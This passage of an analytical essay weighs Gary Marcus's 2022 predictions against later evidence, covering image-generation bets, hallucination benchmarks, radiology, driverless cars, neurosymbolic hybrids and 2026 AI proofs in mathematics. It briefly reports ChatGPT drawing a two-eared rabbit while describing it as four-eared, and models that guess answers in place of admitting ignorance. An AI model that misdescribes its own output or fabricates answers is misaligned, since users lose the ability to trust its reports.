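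Many readers thought Alexander had judged the pictures too generously in his own favor. Surge AI, a company whose workers judge the output of AI models, showed them to ten of its evaluators. Nine accepted the best picture of the cat. They split evenly over the best llama, which had something like a globe where the bell should be, and none saw a farmer or a cathedral in the last scene. Only one of the five scenes passed, and Alexander withdrew his claim.

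In January 2024 Surge AI tested two newer models. Midjourney failed on all 50 of its pictures. DALL-E 3 drew the cat correctly nine times out of ten and the farmer twice, but it never put the bell on the llama's tail or the key in the raven's mouth. Two of its pictures of the fox came close. DALL-E 3 scored two out of five, one short of a win.

The farmer example shows how lenient the rule was. A model that gets a scene right only 20% of the time has an 89% chance of at least one success in ten tries (1 − 0.8^10). The bet therefore tested whether a model could ever draw these scenes, not whether it could draw them reliably.

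In December 2024 Google's Imagen 3 may have passed. Alexander later gave it three out of five and another reader gave it four, but Surge AI did not grade it. The result was clearer on June 1, 2025, when GPT-4o drew all five scenes correctly on the first try, as Alexander reported in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (2025). Branwen agreed that Alexander had won, though he had to allow for the yellow tint of the whole picture to count the ball as red. Branwen was not neutral about scaling, but Marcus did not dispute the result either.

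### New pictures, similar mistakes

Marcus disputed the conclusion. Alexander had introduced the bet as a test of whether AI would "master image compositionality", and Marcus replied in *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap* that success on five prompts does not show mastery of anything so general. The prompts had been public for three years, so companies could have trained on them or on pictures made to match them. He asked GPT-4o for a new scene with five characters in a row on a stage: a one-armed person, a five-legged dog, a three-headed bear, a child carrying a donkey and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels. It failed four times in a row. In one attempt the person had two arms and the bear two heads.

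Marcus was right about mastery, and Alexander had partly conceded this in his own post. Alexander had asked GPT-4o for a picture of a fox with lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper with a particular headline and a raven holding a key, and the result wasn't quite right. He compared the model to a person trying to remember a long list of instructions after hearing it once.

Memorization is a less convincing explanation of the win. Marcus's stage scene was new but also much harder than anything in the bet, with five characters and several unusual bodies, so GPT-4o might have failed because the scene was new or because it was hard. Marcus also tried a new prompt about as hard as the old ones, in which a scientist in a nightclub balances a red basketball on a blue frisbee, and GPT-4o got it right.

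Davis tried ChatGPT on a larger set of requests for pictures of objects and bodies with unusual parts, which he and Marcus had first given to DALL-E 2 in 2022. He allowed three attempts at each picture and explained what was wrong after each failure. *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications* reports that ChatGPT failed on 11 of the 17 pictures in November 2024. When Davis asked for a rabbit with four ears, ChatGPT drew one with two, described it as having four, and did no better after he corrected it. In Davis's second report under that title, in July 2025, the failures had fallen to four, and the wrong pictures were mostly closer to what he wanted.

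The four were an airplane with eagle's wings instead of its own, a coffee cup with many holes, a bicycle with orange pedals and a bicycle with no wheels. The coffee cup is a debatable failure, since ChatGPT drew the holes and Davis objected that the coffee would pour out of them. The wheelless bicycle is more telling because ChatGPT eventually removed the wheels but could not draw the chain. Davis remarked that it apparently had "no idea that a bicycle chain is cyclic". He also tried one new prompt, for a bicycle with both pedals visible, and ChatGPT failed that too.

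The two rounds do not isolate the effect of size. ChatGPT was called 4o on both dates, but in March 2025 OpenAI had replaced the part that draws pictures. Davis measured how quickly the product improved, and on these examples it went from failing most of the time to succeeding most of the time in eight months.

Since 2022, Marcus had tested image models by asking for a horse riding an astronaut. They could draw an astronaut riding a horse but not the reverse, and he argued that a system that understood the words would manage both. *Image generation* reports that Google's Imagen 4 failed all four of his attempts in June 2025. Within days of OpenAI releasing ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April 2026, a user asked it for a horse riding an astronaut who is riding a pelican that is riding a bicycle. Willison (2026) posted the result, which has the figures in the right order, although the astronaut has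 strangely long toes and the model added a road sign that the user hadn't requested.

By then both the horse on the astronaut and the pelican on the bicycle were well-known tests, so a company might have trained on each. It is much less likely to have trained on the two stacked together, so the picture is some evidence of compositionality. Still, this is a single picture that someone chose to post, and there is no count of failed attempts. Marcus has predicted that clear failures of compositionality will still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

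### How often models guess

A model could draw every picture on these lists and still be unreliable. For written answers, reliability can now be measured much better than in 2022. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of factual recall for the evaluation company Artificial Analysis, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. The current version has 3,000 questions and leaves out those that had become so easy that they no longer distinguished between models, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

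The test marks each response as correct, partly correct, wrong or not attempted. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as

wrong / (wrong + partly correct + not attempted)

The hallucination rate measures how often a model makes something up instead of admitting that it doesn't know, so it excludes correct answers. If a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, gets 15 wrong and declines the other 15, its hallucination rate is 15 out of 30, or 50%, even though only 15% of its responses were false.

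Leading models differ widely on this. In November 2026 the rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for its GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported a rate of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in late October. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a rate of 11%, and its Gemini 4 Argon had 4%, the lowest of any model.

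A low hallucination rate doesn't show that a model knows the answers, because a model that declined every question would score 0%. The company also publishes a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% of the questions correctly, more than any other model, but its net score was 46, so it must have answered about 22% wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score, 54, which together with its hallucination rate implies that it answered about 59% correctly and 5% wrongly. Carbon would probably be better for drafting a legal brief, though someone looking for ideas might prefer Fable 5.1.

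Marcus predicted that hallucinations would persist, and they have. But all of these are large, recent models, so a gap between 4% and 59% is hard to explain by a limit that applies to every large language model. It has more to do with how companies train their models to answer or decline. OpenAI has also shown that the rate can fall quickly. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51%, down from 92% for its predecessor. (Those figures come from the earlier version of the test, so they do not show that the rate rose again with GPT-6.2.)

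These rates show that some of the most capable models still guess more often than not when they can't give the right answer, which is close to Marcus's complaint. But the questions are hard and test a model's recall, so the rates don't show how often a model misleads people in ordinary use.

### Radiology and driverless cars

Marcus has so far been right about jobs in radiology, one of his essay's two examples where mistakes can kill. Hinton had expected deep learning to outperform radiologists by about 2021, but in 2025 American hospitals offered a record number of training places in the field and had trouble filling their vacancies. That year Hinton told The New York Times that he had spoken too broadly and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

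However, jobs are an indirect measure of how well the software works. Radiologists also choose which scans to order, talk to patients and advise other doctors. A hospital may want a person to take responsibility for the diagnosis even if a program reads the scan as well as its staff do. Cheaper and faster readings could also lead doctors to order more scans.

Driverless cars have done better than Marcus's essay suggested. By early 2026 Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, was selling rides with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and several other American cities. Its researchers compared 56.7 million miles of such driving, up to January 2025, with human driving in the same areas and estimated that its cars had 85% fewer crashes causing serious injury. Waymo was studying its own cars, but the study covers far more driving than the single Tesla incident in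 Marcus's essay. Tesla was well behind Waymo and began its taxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in each car.

Marcus's point about outliers still applies to Waymo, although the result is usually a traffic jam and not a crash. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars can cross a junction when its lights are out, but they sometimes send a request for remote staff to confirm that it is safe. So many cars sent requests at once that some sat blocking the road. Waymo suspended the service until the power was back.

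## Are today's systems the hybrids Marcus asked for?

Besides joking about cars, LeCun answered Marcus seriously in *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence*, an essay he wrote with Jacob Browning, a philosopher at New York University, and published in the magazine Noema in June 2022. Browning and LeCun agreed with Marcus that human-like AI must manipulate symbols, but they denied that anyone has to build the ability in.

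### Hurdles and walls

Browning and LeCun began with earlier walls that neural networks had got past. In the 1960s the networks could not learn non-linear functions, in which the output isn't just a weighted sum of the inputs. Backpropagation, a method for calculating how to adjust each connection, solved that in the 1980s. The networks were then hard to train, and later they lacked data and computing power. By 2012 ImageNet, a huge collection of labeled photos, and graphics chips had supplied both. Critics next objected that people had to label all this data by hand, but GPT-3 learned from unlabeled text.

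Their next premise was that everyone in deep learning accepts the need for symbol manipulation. In arithmetic, for example, (3 − 2) − 1 is 0 but 3 − (2 − 1) is 2, so a system has to apply exact rules in the right order and can't rely on a close guess. The remaining dispute was whether programmers must install the symbols and rules as a separate module or whether a network can learn them from examples, as children learn long multiplication.

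Browning and LeCun had a technical objection to the module. Training makes small adjustments to a network's parameters, so the output has to be differentiable, meaning that it varies smoothly with them. A rule that gives either 0 or 2, with nothing in between, has no slope to follow, so backpropagation can't train a network through it in the usual way. They also feared that forcing all reasoning through hand-written rules would keep deep learning from finding solutions that programmers had not thought of.

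Language models in 2022 could do some symbolic reasoning, though not reliably. If such reasoning comes in degrees, as Browning and LeCun thought, better training may fix the models' mistakes. They attributed to Marcus the view that a system either has this ability or lacks it, in which case the mistakes would show a limit that better training can't overcome.

They applied their lesson from history unevenly. They gave little weight to deep learning's past failures because researchers had overcome them, yet they counted 40 years of work without a breakthrough against hybrids. But they also said that people should go on studying hybrids and use whatever works.

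### A learned hybrid

Marcus answered that August in a Noema essay, *Deep Learning Alone Isn't Getting Us To Human-Like AI*. He distinguished how a system develops from how it works once it has developed. He argued that a finished system that uses both neural networks and symbols is a hybrid, even if it learned the symbols from data.

He called the argument from history a weak induction, since start-up valuations had also kept rising until they crashed. He also doubted it because networks do badly when new cases differ from their training data. Google's Minerva, then the leading model for mathematics, scored 50% on a hard high school exam but struggled to multiply four-digit numbers.

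Marcus also denied having said that symbol manipulation must be innate. In his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*, he had judged it unlikely but possible that symbol manipulation is learned. He thought that something has to be innate, either symbol manipulation itself or some undiscovered mechanism for acquiring it. He pointed to experiments in his lab in which infants learned abstract patterns and applied them to new examples. He also argued that a little built-in structure makes learning more efficient, as in LeCun's own convolutional networks, whose wiring constrains how they learn from images.

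Marcus's definition of a hybrid is reasonable, but it makes his forecast harder to test. Suppose a network trained only on text learned to multiply numbers of any length without mistakes. LeCun could call that a success for deep learning, while Marcus could call the network a learned hybrid.

A better way to locate the disagreement is Marcus's division of systems into three classes:

- systems with symbol manipulation built in, such as programming languages
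- systems that start without it but can acquire it, given the right data and training
- systems that cannot fully acquire it, even with adequate training

Marcus thought, with some caveats, that the deep learning systems of 2022 could not fully learn symbol manipulation. Browning and LeCun thought these systems could, and had already partly done so. Experiments could answer this question however "hybrid" is defined.

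### LeCun turns against language models

LeCun has since become about as harsh on LLMs as Marcus. He told an audience in April 2026 that the industry's bet on LLMs reaching human-level intelligence was "complete BS", according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), which paraphrased him as considering the approach essentially a dead end. He and Browning had already written in 2022 that scaling alone would not produce human-like intelligence, so his view has changed less than the quote suggests. LeCun also has a stake, since his company AMI Labs had just raised over $1 billion to develop an alternative when he spoke.

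*Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) describes that alternative. A world model takes the current state of the world and an action the system is considering, and predicts the resulting state. The system can then search for a series of actions that reaches its goal. To make this manageable, the model leaves out details nobody could predict. A robot about to knock a glass off a table needs to predict that the glass will break, but not where each splinter will land.

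Marcus also wants AI to have world models, but ones that draw on explicit symbols and on knowledge people have already written down. LeCun wants the system to learn its own abstractions as continuous numbers, and he says that the search should not take place in language. So LeCun's criticism of LLMs supports Marcus's doubts about them but not his remedy. LeCun concedes that an LLM is no longer a "pure LLM" if it generates many candidate answers and another network chooses among them, but both parts of that system are neural.

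### Three kinds of system

When a reasoning model works in text alone, the network does all the problem-solving. If asked to multiply 4,827 by 3,916, it might write out partial products and add them up, but it predicts every digit. No program enforces the rules of arithmetic, so only the network can catch a wrong digit.

DeepSeek's R1 was trained partly with symbolic programs that used rules to mark its answers. Those programs are not used when R1 answers a user. Marcus distinguishes between how a system develops and how it works, and by that distinction the programs don't make R1 a hybrid. R1 might still be one if it has learned to manipulate symbols internally.

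Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, does have symbolic parts while it works. The network can write a short program to multiply the two numbers. A harness, ordinary software around the network, passes the program to an interpreter. The interpreter follows fixed rules and returns 18,902,532, which the network uses to select its next step. The multiplication will be right every time, though the network may have misinterpreted the question or written the wrong program.

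A network can write a mathematical proof as code for Lean, a program that tests whether each step follows from the axioms and earlier results. Lean helps to find the proof if the network repeatedly uses its error messages to revise rejected drafts, but it only certifies the proof if it checks it once, after the network has written the whole thing.

### The claim of vindication

In a post on X on May 9, Marcus (2026) wrote of his essay that "the substance of the article was 100% correct". He said he had argued that scaling LLMs would not lead to AGI and that researchers would have to add symbolic tools. He called Claude Code a neurosymbolic hybrid because it uses code interpreters and a harness written in symbolic code.

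The interpreter is a good example because people designed its rules and it is not differentiable, so it counts as symbolic even on Browning and LeCun's narrower definition. Claude Code also resembles AlphaGo, which Marcus had praised in the essay for combining networks with search. The harness is a poor example, because ordinary code surrounds every neural network. If that made a system a hybrid, GPT-3 would have been one too, and Marcus could not have used it to show the limits of deep learning alone. Browning and LeCun had dismissed that kind of argument as "semantics" four years earlier.

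In October 2026 critics replied that Marcus was relabeling formal verification, the use of software such as Lean to check proofs, as neurosymbolic AI. The criticism is a little unfair, because the essay had already listed formal proofs among the advantages of symbols.

The critics' better objection was that the idea of networks using external symbols came from connectionism, the tradition that explains thinking through neural networks. Browning and LeCun had written that deep learning aims to use symbols correctly in the world and doesn't require symbols inside the machine. A person who multiplies on paper relies on written symbols, but that doesn't show how their brain works. Similarly, Claude Code's interpreter makes the whole system a hybrid by Marcus's definition but leaves open whether the network could have learned to do without it.

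### The mathematics of 2026

The evidence from mathematics is the hardest to interpret. On October 6, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced results from an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the release contained 722 papers on 372 open problems. OpenAI counted 63% of these problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the full solutions cover about 6% of them.

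One result concerned the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The zeros that matter have real parts between 0 and 1, and the Riemann hypothesis is that those real parts all equal 1/2. OpenAI's model proved that none is above 7/8. This limits the error in the standard estimate of the number of primes below x to roughly x^(7/8). For x = 10^16 that is about 10^14, against about 10^8 if the Riemann hypothesis is true, ignoring smaller factors. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that human experts have since worked through the proof.

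Six weeks later, on November 20, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Maier explained in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that Alpöge published a four-page note and the Lean code but no paper. The code was about 17 million lines long. Rubinstein reported in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all of it compiled and relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, and that a second, independently written checker also accepted it.

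On December 2, djbinder (2026) wrote in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that AIs, or people with heavy help from them, had solved dozens of open problems in the previous few months. djbinder also judged that the leading systems had become superhuman at finding such solutions.

### Marcus's reading of the proofs

Marcus called the Riemann proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but denied that AI had found it alone. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) argued that the proof depended on months of guidance from an exceptional mathematician, on Lean, and on mathlib, a library of over two million lines of mathematics that people had written for Lean. Few other fields have anything similar or let a program check an answer so decisively. He compared the result to Deep Blue's 1997 chess victory over Garry Kasparov, a feat of brute force that did not carry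 over to much else.

Alpöge's guidance is a good reason to doubt that AGI has arrived, but it has no bearing on whether neural networks need symbols, because a human collaborator is not a symbolic module. By his account, Claude also contributed more than brute force. In a statement quoted at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge wrote that he had led the way to the right setting and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

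The proof derives from an argument by the mathematician Stepanov for function fields, where polynomials play much the same role as whole numbers. Stepanov used multiplicity, the number of times a polynomial has the same root, which one can find by differentiating. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent, so Alpöge and Claude imitated multiplicity with a chain of constructions called theta lifts. Claude proposed that the chain should have √X links for a sum of length X, or 1,000 links for a sum of length one million. Alpöge works for the company that makes Claude, so he is not a neutral witness, but this is a mathematical idea of a kind that Lean does not supply.

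The October results also fit the Deep Blue comparison badly. Only 78 of OpenAI's 372 results, or 21%, were counterexamples, which brute force would naturally explain because a program can try many cases and check each one. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognized a favorite technique of his in solutions to two very different problems and called the solutions "deeply creative".

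Marcus has a stronger case with Lean. Written versions of the Riemann proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Torres (2026) in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, so nobody could have checked it by reading. But the same proof raises a problem for one of the essay's arguments for hybrids, that explicit symbols would be easier to inspect than a neural network. Every step is explicit and a computer has checked them all, but mathematicians do not yet understand the argument. Two days after the announcement, Rubinstein's working guide was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove.

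### What models can do without the tools

The best evidence that a network can reason without symbolic help while it works comes from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard. OpenAI said that its model had no tools or internet access and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. DeepMind's 2024 system had used Lean and reached the silver standard. Its 2025 model did better without Lean, though much else had also changed. Olympiad problems are far easier than the open problems of 2026, but they require long chains of exact reasoning, and in 2022 Minerva had struggled with multiplication.

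A result from August 2026 suggests that models can also make discoveries before Lean is used. While working on the Riemann hypothesis, Claude found a new result about the zeta function and wrote it up as a paper. According to Anthropic, two of its mathematicians then examined the result while Claude and another employee translated it into Lean. Lean seems to have been used only to check the result, although Claude may have used other software to find it.

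The October release is less informative than its size suggests. Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*), so they did not need the kind of guidance Alpöge gave. Only 42% came with a complete Lean proof. But the other 58% may have depended on Lean or other checkers during training or the search, and by October 10 OpenAI had published prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten results. The day after the release, Marcus (2026), in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao*, asked whether the model had written each proof in one go before Lean checked it or had revised it in response to Lean's feedback, and he was right that OpenAI's report did not answer this.

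An experiment could separate the two readings. Researchers would test one model, with and without an interpreter and Lean, on new problems that grow steadily longer than any it trained on. If the model stayed accurate without the tools, it would have learned to follow rules, as Browning and LeCun expected. If it failed as the problems grew, larger models failed in the same way, and the tools fixed the failures, Marcus would be right about what networks lack. For existing proofs, OpenAI and Anthropic could publish logs showing when Lean first ran and how many drafts it rejected.
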